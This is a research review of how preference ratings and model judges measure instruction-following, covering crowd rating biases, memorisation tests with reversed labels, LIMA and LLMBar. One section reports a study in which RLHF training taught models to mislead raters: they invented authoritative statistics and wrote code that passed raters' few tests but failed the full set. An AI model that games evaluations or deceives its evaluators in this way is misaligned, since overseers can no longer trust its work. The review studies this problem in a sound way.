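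The assertive responses were more relevant but less accurate, so a preference for them involves more than style. The right balance between relevance and accuracy depends on the user. Someone who wants a product description may be happy with the assertive version, but someone who wants to know which berries are safe to eat should not be. An overall score can't separate the two cases.

Responses can also be more confident without being better. At the same quality score, responses from Llama 2 13B Chat were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B. Meta trained the Llama model with a reward model, while Cohere trained Command on preference scores in a different way. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that training against a reward model increases a model's confidence faster than its quality, though the two models also differ in other ways.

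### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested raters with a mix of correct and deliberately flawed answers. They took 40 general-knowledge questions from the set used to evaluate Vicuna, had GPT-4 answer each one in 12 ways, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't made the intended mistakes. The flawed answers had made-up names, bad advice, or the spelling or grammar of an English learner. Each type of answer came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

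Some of the errors were obvious. The answer with major errors to a question about how to deal with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The crowd consisted of 377 American raters, who had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. A second group consisted of 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The paper calls them experts, but the degree could be in any subject. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where every version starts at 1000.

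| Version of the answer | Crowd | Raters with a master's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd raters scored the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to preferring the long answer about 58% of the time (counting a tie as half). Raters with a master's degree scored the correct answer 137 points higher, which corresponds to preferring it about 69% of the time. When both answers were 100 words long, the crowd raters preferred the correct one only about 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the raters with a master's degree.

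To test whether the crowd had seen the errors but thought a fuller answer made up for them, Wu and Aji repeated the comparison with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave the short correct answers 963 and the short answers with major errors 955. People who had noticed the coffee advice and forgiven it should have marked it down here, so most probably hadn't noticed it or hadn't thought about it.

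Some of this may reflect inattention rather than a preference for style. Raters who click at random pull every version's rating towards 1000, and the crowd's ratings are all fairly close to that. But random clicking would not favour longer answers, and the crowd preferred the longer version of every type. The raters with a master's degree did too, as did GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

The questions set no word limit or other requirement, and even the worst answers were on topic. The experiment therefore shows that crowd raters are poor at catching false statements, but doesn't test whether they would notice when an answer breaks an instruction.

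### Models trained to win approval

If raters approve of convincing mistakes, then training a model on their approval could teach it to make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference optimisation.)

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For the reading task, one model trained with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had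 shown that human evaluators mostly try a few simple tests.

People then judged whether responses from before and after this training were correct. The reading task had 35 raters, who were given three minutes per question. Many were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

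| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong responses that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column only covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares raters' mistakes on the same questions. After training, the reading model invented statistics that sounded authoritative and no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read and often passed the few tests that a rater wrote but failed the full set. Raters made more mistakes on the later programs despite spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540).

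Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame much of this result on major bugs in the training. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check the answer. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in nearly nine cases out of ten was too little to answer the question. They repeated the experiment that used Arena votes with full passages and a newer base model, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human test or the programming experiment. Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to read it.

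The criticism is serious for the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, because a model that can't see the passage can only learn to sound right. It matters less for the finding about raters, who had the passage and still approved 70% of the wrong answers once the arguments had improved. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, and the raters had three. They had to depend largely on the argument, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people with other abilities might do better.

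### Raters with more time and knowledge

The raters in all of these experiments were short of time, and few were experts on what they were judging. A defender of ratings can reply that the results only discredit ratings from hurried, inexpert people. The graduate students who took the time to fact-check Arena battles favoured GPT-4-Turbo more strongly than the crowd had.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd raters consistently gave messages higher empathy ratings than trained experts did. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to collect better data for reward models, found that people working alone made less reliable choices than people working with a language model that could check facts.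 The difference was greatest for tasks with objective answers.

Showing raters the evidence also helps them judge correctness. In a test from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters saw the source material beside two answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equal, and in the other 57 they chose the more correct answer 41 times, or 72%. A model judge had decided which answer was more correct, so this result also depends on the model's accuracy, and with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

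The effect of citations on votes varies with the setting. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. Users preferred responses with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), so users seem to have rewarded the appearance of sourcing. But on *SciArena* (2025), where people vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that supported the claim. A later analysis of SciArena votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that having many citations slightly lowered a response's chance of winning. The two sites differ in their questions and probably in their voters, so it's hard to say which difference made SciArena's voters more careful.

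*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, is the most thorough test with experts and also the most informative about instruction-following. It gave models 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or slide deck from a set of files. Professionals from each occupation then compared the results with a human expert's work, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the professionals explained their choices in writing.

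When expert raters preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. This was the main reason for losses by Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all of which newer models have since replaced. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files, ignored the data provided or used the wrong format. An expert with an hour to spend can find these failures.

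Appearance still affected the ratings. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and was especially strong on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, with work that matched or beat the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did particularly well on the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors. The professionals may have been right to care about appearance, since a client who orders a slide deck also expects it to be readable. Their written reasons may also be incomplete. If they judge as Hosking's raters seem to have done, a badly laid-out file could make them look harder for a missed instruction.

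## The case that ordinary prompts cannot tell following from memorisation

Even if every rater were as careful as the professionals in GDPval and never mistook a wrong response for a right one, their ratings might not show that a model follows instructions. A rater sees only the response, so if the model would have written the same thing without using the instruction, the rater can't tell whether the model used it.

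Language models train on enormous amounts of text, and most test prompts ask for things that are common in it, such as summaries, advice or the sentiment of a review. A model can learn which response usually goes with which kind of prompt. The argument is that a good response to a common prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether the model used the instruction, because a model relying on these learned associations would be almost as likely to produce it.

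A good response to a familiar prompt is weak evidence that a model is following instructions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that uses instructions responds well to such a prompt 95% of the time, and one that relies on habit does so 90% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after one good response, be about 51% confident that it came from the model that uses instructions. If habit succeeded on the prompt only 5% of the time, and the other model still succeeded 95% of the time, one good response should make them 95% confident.

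Sometimes the overlap between tests and training is deliberate. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the developers of two open model families, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, included training data for IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions, in the later stages of training.

### Training on spoiled instructions

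In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested what models learn from instruction tuning by degrading the instructions. They used a public collection of over 800 English tasks, in which a prompt contains a definition of the task, one or two worked examples and an input. They tuned T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others.

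In the first experiment, they cut each definition down to the list of allowed answers. For example, one task shows a short story with two possible middles and asks which makes the story incoherent, 1 or 2. Its simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with no fixed list of answers, such as writing a question about a paragraph, they deleted the whole definition. Models tuned and tested this way did almost as well as models tuned and tested with the full definitions.

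The second experiment kept the definitions but used misleading training examples, whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained on correct examples performed slightly better.

Kung and Peng investigated where the gains from tuning came from by adding a baseline that picks at random from the allowed answers. It got 42.6% of classification items right. Before tuning, T5 gave an allowed answer only 27% of the time and the right one 12.8% of the time. After tuning on a single item per task, these figures rose to 97% and 43%. Learning which answers are allowed would be enough to produce this 30-point gain in accuracy, even if the model hadn't learned to follow instructions. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, and learning the allowed answers can't by itself explain the last 9 points.

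The baseline also changed a comparison between models. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34%, worse than guessing, because about a third of its answers weren't on the list. When both models had to choose from the list, T0 scored 51.3% and T5, tuned on ten items per task, scored 47.1%.

These experiments are weaker evidence of memorisation than they first appear, because each left one good source of information in the prompt. The models with simplified definitions still had two correct examples, and the models with misleading examples still had the full definition. Either could be enough to work out the task. The models also used the examples at test time, since misleading ones lowered their scores, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle".

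Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, which is closer to a chatbot than T5. Without the full task definitions, Alpaca lost 3.4 points on classification but 9.6 on tasks where it had to write something, so it made some use of the definitions. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and none trained by preference optimisation.

### Calling a good review "negative"

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, looked for prompts on which habit and the instruction lead to different answers. They took nine datasets that sort texts into two classes, for example positive and negative film reviews, and changed the words the model had to use for the two classes. (A verbalizer is a mapping from classes to words.) Each dataset had twelve mappings, with 100 test items for each:

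| Group | Mappings per dataset | What the model must output for a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3 | "positive", "1" or "yes" |
| Neutral | 6 | "foo", "bar", "sfo", "lax", "lake" or "river" |
| Unnatural | 3 | "negative", "0" or "no" |

Suppose a review calls a film lovely and poignant. Under the natural prompt, the model is instructed to output "positive" for a positive review and "negative" for a negative one. A model that ignores this instruction and classifies the review in the usual way will still be right. The unnatural prompt swaps the two labels, so the correct output is now "negative" and the same model will be wrong. Because the review hasn't changed, a drop in the score should come from the changed instruction.

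GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored almost as well on neutral mappings as on natural ones, but 15.7 points lower on unnatural ones. ChatGPT's score fell by 11.8 points. The largest models from two other families, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must often have given the usual label despite the instruction.

Of the three unnatural mappings, swapping "1" and "0" was the easiest and swapping the datasets' own label names was the hardest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both averaged close to 50% on swapped label names. Asking them to think step by step brought them above chance, but GPT-4 was still 24.3 points below its score with the normal names.

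An average near 50% suggests guessing, but a model can get there in other ways. Suppose it classifies texts correctly a share *a* of the time and applies the swapped mapping a share *f* of the time. Its expected accuracy is then

f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

With a = 0.95 and f = 0.5, this gives 50%, although the model understands nearly every text and never guesses. The model would also average 50% if it always applied the mapping on half the datasets and never on the others.

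When the label names were swapped, GPT-4 lost only 5 points on film reviews but 99 on SICK, a dataset that asks whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. A 99-point loss means a fall from near 100% to near zero, so GPT-4 must have given the normal label almost every time. Li and colleagues suggest that entailment needs more reasoning, which would make the swap harder to apply. But if that were the only problem, the score should be nearer 50%. GPT-4 may have treated the swapped labels as a mistake in the prompt, or the usual meaning of "contradiction" may have been too strong to override.

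Either way, the problem did not show on the ordinary prompts. GPT-4 was almost perfect on SICK with the normal labels, so a rater who checked every answer would have found almost nothing wrong.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Kung and Peng's results suggest that a little instruction tuning mostly teaches a small model the form of an answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a similar claim about a much larger model in *LIMA*, but saw it as good news. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach the format.

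"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd raters compared its responses to 300 prompts with those of other assistants, and rated LIMA's equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 58% with Google's Bard. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave similar results.

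The evidence for the hypothesis therefore came mainly from preference ratings. If crowd raters respond largely to style, their ratings will stop improving once a model has learned the style, and 1,000 examples will look sufficient whether or not more training would teach the model anything else.

Zhou's team also checked 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. But 43 of those 50 prompts had a training example with a related format. The team added 13 prompts to the other seven to get a set of 20 with no such example, and LIMA met the requirements on 16. That is promising, but with so few prompts the true failure rate could be from about 6% to 44%. These prompts were also unfamiliar only relative to the 1,000 tuning examples. One asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin, and LLaMA's pretraining data probably included plenty of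 Carlin. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who wrote the training prompts and the people who wrote the test prompts had significant contact beforehand.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, directly compared ratings with correct answers. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. GPT-4o then judged the two copies' responses.

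| Task | Correct: LIMA data / task data | Preferred by GPT-4o: LIMA data / task data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 14.7% / 46.5% | 84.4% / 0.24% |
| Questions needing several steps | 21% / 36% | 20% / 57% |

On maths, GPT-4o almost always preferred the chattier model, which was right less than a third as often as the other model. On the other task it preferred the more accurate one, so ratings don't always go wrong this way. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more examples. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

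Vergara-Browne's team replied that the hypothesis had never been precise enough to test, and proposed a new version. They measure the length of the shortest program, including any data it contains, that gets a pretrained model to a chosen score on a task. Their version is that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school maths. On IFEval, the models needed a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores, which is tiny compared with the terabytes used in pretraining. Raghavendra's results suggest that reaching a higher score may take a much longer program.

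Vergara-Browne and colleagues also give a baseline for IFEval. An Olmo 3 7B model with random weights scored 26.6% after adaptation, compared with 68.5% for the pretrained version. Some checks are probably easy to pass by accident, since a model that writes gibberish may well avoid a forbidden word. As in Kung and Peng's study, part of the score requires no understanding of the instruction.

Other work supports a milder version of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that the simplest changes from later training mostly restyle responses, such as by having the model work through numbered steps, but also make correct answers more consistent. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a 1-billion-parameter model, a small amount of tuning was enough to teach the form of a response, and reinforcement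 learning then improved the reasoning.

The hypothesis doesn't imply that models memorise. A model might learn to use instructions during pretraining and need only a little tuning to start doing so in conversation. But if the hypothesis is true, it is risky to treat a jump in ratings after tuning as proof that the model has learned to follow instructions, because a change of format could produce the same jump.

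### Objections to the reversed labels

Hardly anyone wants a model to call good reviews negative, so a developer might reasonably not care if it can't. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a later test built from instructions that go against training conventions, concedes that its requests need not be useful in practice and compares them to questions in an IQ test. Their lack of practical use is a fair objection to calling a model useless for failing them, but a weaker defence of testing with ordinary prompts, because users do make requests that go against a model's habits, such as asking for ten pieces of advice without a list.

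Neutral mappings avoid much of the problem. Labelling a positive review "foo" is arbitrary but doesn't contradict anything, and a model is unlikely to have memorised that label for that review. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did nearly as well with neutral labels as with natural ones, so Li's study is also good evidence that strong models in 2023 could follow an instruction when habit alone couldn't supply the answer.

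A second objection is that failure on reversed labels may show a strong prior, meaning an expectation from training that the model weighs against the prompt. A model that memorises makes no use of the instruction, whereas a model with a strong prior uses it but may be outweighed. Several results fit the second description better:

- With a later version of GPT-4, adding four worked examples raised accuracy on swapped label names from 58.4% to 88.4%, close to its 91.7% with normal names. ChatGPT gained only about 4 points.
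- Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models examples with reversed labels and no instruction. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score meant that the model had followed the examples. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models barely changed their answers.
- The same study found that PaLM, a Google model, fell to 31% but that its instruction-tuned versions never went clearly below 50%. Tuning seems to have strengthened the prior.
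- *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones, although the training included no reversed labels.
- *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model did switch to reversed sentiment labels, but only after many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona.

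Small models may be different. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they matched the reversed labels in their examples only about half the time (52.6% on film reviews), as they would by guessing.

The objection changes the diagnosis, but it doesn't make ordinary prompts more informative. When the model's prior and the instruction favour the same answer, a high score can't show how much weight the model gave to each.

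The models are also old. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer ones, using descriptions of a penalty shootout in which each side shoots five times. In one version, a team scores by missing the net. The model still only has to count to five, but the usual rule gives the wrong winner. DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, which reason at length before answering, were right every time under the normal rules and all six altered sets. Some models not trained to reason this way did worse, most of all Gemma 2 27B, whose accuracy fell from 81% to 48% when misses scored.

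So the better models can now handle reversal alone, at least on a task this simple. Even DeepSeek-R1 fell to 88% on the missing rule when the prompt included three worked examples, although it also made a few more mistakes under normal rules. Albright and colleagues warn that wrong answers don't prove that real-world habits are to blame, because they may be chance errors.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

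A single score can't show whether a model is following instructions, relying on a strong prior or responding from habit, but a set of scores on matched prompts can. The table shows the expected results for three hypothetical models that each classify 95% of reviews correctly.

| Model | Natural labels | Arbitrary labels | Reversed labels | Reversed labels with more examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
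| Follows the instruction | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Follows it, but has a strong prior | 95% | about 95% | well below 95% | rises towards 95% |
| Runs on habit | 95% | 0–50% | 5% | stays near 5% |

The habit model scores zero on arbitrary labels if it keeps writing "positive", and about 50% if it has learned only to pick one of the words offered, as Kung and Peng's baseline does. GPT-4's 2023 averages fit the middle row. All three models look the same in the first column, which covers most ordinary test prompts.

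It also helps to calculate the score a model would get by ignoring the rule, which often differs from the score it would get by guessing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for ChatGPT on tasks with negated or reversed rules. Guessing would give 50% and ignoring the rule would give 0%, so scores of 70–80% suggest that ChatGPT used the rule imperfectly. In the shootout where misses score, a model that counts perfectly but applies the normal rule is right only when the teams tie, which happens in about 25% of random games. Gemma's 48% is well above that, so it probably applied the new rule some of the time.

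Researchers can also change the training and compare the results. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, reused Li's datasets and mappings on models built from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Models followed the label instructions more accurately when their tuning data included instructions about output format. A low score on reversed labels may therefore result from what the last round of tuning left out rather than from a limit on what the model can learn.

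When a model's training data is public, as with Olmo 3, researchers can search it for a kind of instruction before testing the model on it. If that kind of instruction is rare or absent, a good response is much better evidence of generalisation, and human ratings of such responses would be too. For closed models, outsiders have to guess which instructions are unfamiliar to the model, and a test that was unfamiliar when it was released may be in the training data a year later.

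## Whether model judges pick the response that follows the instruction

Testing a model with an unfamiliar instruction also requires checking whether its response followed the instruction. If a model judge does the checking, researchers can test the judge with a meta-evaluation, which gives it pairs of responses where they already know which one is better.

Human votes are a poor standard for testing whether model judges pick the response that follows the instruction. Zeng and colleagues found pairs in earlier preference datasets in which neither response was better. In one pair, the instruction asks for a yes-or-no question, and the responses are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The dataset lists the lunch question as better, but both responses follow the instruction, so a judge could prefer the meeting question without having misread anything.

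### How LLMBar works

Zeng's team built their own test, LLMBar, from 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They took 100 "natural" pairs from the existing datasets, and edited or discarded any that had no objectively better response. In the other 319, the "adversarial" set, the wrong response tends to look better than the right one. The team made these in four ways:

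- Neighbor (134 pairs): They took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same dataset. The right response is usually a weak model's response to the first instruction, and the wrong one is a better writer's response to the second.
- GPTInst (92 pairs): GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT responded to it.
- GPTOut (47 pairs): GPT-4 wrote a response to the original instruction that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect.
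- Manual (46 pairs): The researchers wrote the pairs themselves. One instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right response is that there was an independence referendum, and the wrong one is a paragraph about the region that never mentions the vote.

For the first three subsets, the team then kept only pairs that were hard for ChatGPT. Four ChatGPT judges compared each pair in both orders, and the team dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand.

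One Neighbor pair begins with an instruction to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The correct answer is 6 × 4² = 96. The weak model answered 144, which the researchers corrected to 96. The neighbouring instruction asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube, without giving a length, and its response explains the method and gives the formula 6s². The judge has to choose between the number 96 and an explanation that doesn't calculate the area.

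The explanation would be the better response to the neighbouring instruction, and it is wrong only because of the "4" in the original instruction. Someone who saw the two responses without the instruction would probably prefer the explanation. A judge that picks 96 either used the instruction or favours short answers. Favouring short answers would also lead it to the right choice in the Catalonia pair.

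### GPT-4, ChatGPT and the early reward models

The table shows how often two judges from 2023 picked the right response. Guessing would give 50%.

| Adversarial subset | ChatGPT, plain prompt | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 17.9% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 29.3% | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 43.6% | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Manual | 37.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Average | 32.0% | 73.1% | 82.8% |

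Two early reward models and a similar preference model did as badly as ChatGPT, with averages between 31% and 38%. Scores that far below chance mean the models systematically favoured the wrong response, as they would if they judged by surface quality. On the natural pairs, the same three models scored 64–70%, and GPT-4 with the plain prompt scored 93.5%.

On older tests, including a sample of MT-Bench votes, the judges all scored about the same. A researcher who chose a judge by its agreement with those votes would have seen little reason to pay for GPT-4, which cost 30 times as much as ChatGPT.

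### Prompts that helped and one that didn't

The plain prompt has the judge choose which response is "better for the given instruction" without defining "better". Zeng's team added three rules. The judge should first consider whether a response carries out the instruction precisely, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and detail. It should treat doing more or less than instructed as a failure to follow the instruction, and ignore the order of the responses. The team then combined these rules with other techniques.

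| Prompt for GPT-4 | Right on adversarial pairs | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules, explain before choosing | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Rules, several judges discuss the pair | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| Rules, reconsider if order changes the verdict | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Rules, write questions to check first | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Rules, write own response first | 82.6% | 88.0% |
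| Rules, write questions and own response | 82.8% | 88.2% |

The rules alone account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points gained. This suggests that GPT-4 could probably detect many of the failures it accepted with the plain prompt, but was judging by a different standard. The same rules did not help ChatGPT, whose score fell from 32.0% to 30.6%.

The questions the judge writes are specific to the instruction. When the instruction requested three tips for staying healthy, GPT-4 wrote a question about whether the response gave exactly three. The judge can also write its own response first and compare the others with it. In the cube example, a judge that had already calculated 96 would immediately identify which response matched.

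Asking GPT-4 for an explanation first lowered its score by 4.2 points, although this technique often helps models solve problems. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the explanations often favoured the response with better surface quality even more strongly. This is plausible, because a judge that must give reasons can write more praise for a paragraph about cubes than for the number 96, and its choice then follows what it has written. But the drop is only about a dozen pairs, and the study didn't count how often explanations favoured the wrong response for this reason.

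*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 25 open models as judges. On the same adversarial pairs, the judges averaged 53.5% without an explanation and 53.6% with one. The harm to GPT-4 may not be general, but explanations didn't help these judges either.

### Selected pairs and a small human sample

The researchers selected pairs that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, so ChatGPT's 32% accuracy is largely a product of that selection, and GPT-4's 73.1% shouldn't be read as its accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The selection would also lower the scores of other models with similar preferences, perhaps including the reward model trained on language models' choices. GPT-4 might also have had an unfair advantage on the GPTOut pairs, since it wrote the wrong responses.

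A few of LLMBar's labels are debatable. For the instruction "Make up a nickname for me", the response labelled correct asks the user for an interesting fact first, and the one labelled incorrect offers the nickname "Nickname". That nickname is useless, but the user asked for one and the other response doesn't supply any.

Zeng and colleagues put human experts at 95% on the adversarial set. The experts were authors of the paper who had not worked on the pairs, and two of them agreed on 57 of 60. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. It is also a rate of agreement, while the judges' scores measure accuracy. If each expert is right a share *a* of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share

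a² + (1 − a)²

of the pairs. Agreement of 95% then implies that each is right about 97% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true accuracy is lower.

The researchers also told the experts to pick the response that better followed the instruction, which was clearer guidance than GPT-4 got from the plain prompt. GPT-4's 80.8% with the rules is therefore the fairer comparison, and it is still far below the experts' score.

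### Judges after GPT-4

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested 38 language models on LLMBar, using a prompt with Zeng's rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 88.6% on the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o 84.5% and the open Llama 3.1 405B 83.1%. One large reward model, Nemotron-4 340B, reached 84.6%, so not all reward models now score below chance. Small judges still score lower. In *VERA* (2026), special training raised a judge with 14 billion parameters from 57.1% to 70.2%, still below GPT-4's 2023 score with the plain prompt.

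Liu's team also gave GPT-4o the judging prompts of three public leaderboards. They measured its accuracy on LLMBar and how often it matched human choices in a sample of 200 MT-Bench pairs.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench, human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng's rules | 84.5% | 79.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| WildBench | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 70.2% | 83.7% |

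All three leaderboard prompts made GPT-4o better at matching human choices and worse at picking the response that followed the instruction. The MT-Bench differences come to only about eight pairs, and among the 25 open models only Arena-Hard's prompt had both effects. Both effects were stronger when those models assessed several aspects of quality separately before choosing. Their agreement with human choices rose from 70.7% to 72.5%, while their LLMBar score fell from 53.5% to 42.3%. A developer who tunes a judge's prompt to agree with votes could easily make it worse at judging instruction-following.

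By March 2026, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) described both LLMBar and RewardBench 2, a 2025 test, as close to saturation, meaning that the best judges get nearly every item right. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 instructions with limits that a program can check, and the judge has to find the one good response among four. *JudgeBench*, on which GPT-4o did little better than guessing, is still harder, but it measures whether judges recognise correct answers to difficult problems.

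### Instruction-following compared with fluency

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (June 2026), Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues studied ways of steering a model towards a topic, with OLMo 2 32B as the judge. To check the judge, they scored about 1,200 responses themselves from 0 to 2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the judge was 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction-following.

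In almost half of the disagreements about instruction-following (176 of 371), the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Typically, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the response explained what a belief is. The judge accepted this as relevant, while the researchers thought the response had missed the point. According to Macocco and colleagues, agreement on instruction-following is close to agreement on the other criteria once this mismatch is taken into account.

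That identifies the problem, but these disagreements still count against the judge. Agreement on any criterion would improve if the largest group of disagreements were excluded. These cases are also much like the cube pair, since a definition of belief is a good response to a similar but different instruction. The result may not carry over to stronger judges or to ordinary responses. Small models produced the texts, which were at most 100 tokens long, and steering had made many of the texts repetitive.

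Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found the reverse in November. Their annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and judged, among other things, which response "completes the user's request" and which was more human-like. All twelve model judges matched the annotators better on completing the request than on human-likeness. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.5 out of 100 on completing the request and 40.2 on human-likeness, on a measure that weights both responses and ties equally.

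The two studies probably differ because fluency and naturalness are different qualities. A text that keeps repeating itself is plainly not fluent, but which of two polished responses sounds more human is a matter of taste. Even 58.5 is a modest score, though with only one annotator for each pair, we can't tell how often a second person would also have disagreed with the first.

Using more judges didn't help, because they made many of the same mistakes. Across all the criteria, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28), and their majority vote scored slightly below Gemini alone.

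### Whether judges obey their grading instructions

A judge is a model following an instruction, so it could ignore its grading criteria and rate general quality instead. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that described the grading criteria in increasing detail. The most detailed prompts brought the judges' ratings only slightly closer to human ratings. Perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text, requires no grading prompt, yet it sometimes agreed more closely with human ratings than the judges did, especially on writing quality.

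These results could mean that the judge ignores its criteria and rewards text like its training data, or that it already knows what "coherent" means and gains nothing from a longer definition. We can only distinguish these explanations when the criteria and general quality favour different responses, as they do in LLMBar. There, Zeng's rules improved GPT-4's verdicts but not ChatGPT's, which suggests that the stronger judge could apply an unusual standard and the weaker one mostly couldn't.

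PRIMEAPE offers some further evidence that model judges take the criterion into account. The judges chose the longer response more often than people did, by 6.5 percentage points when judging naturalness but by only 1.4 when judging which response completed the request. If they had applied one general standard, the two differences should have been similar.

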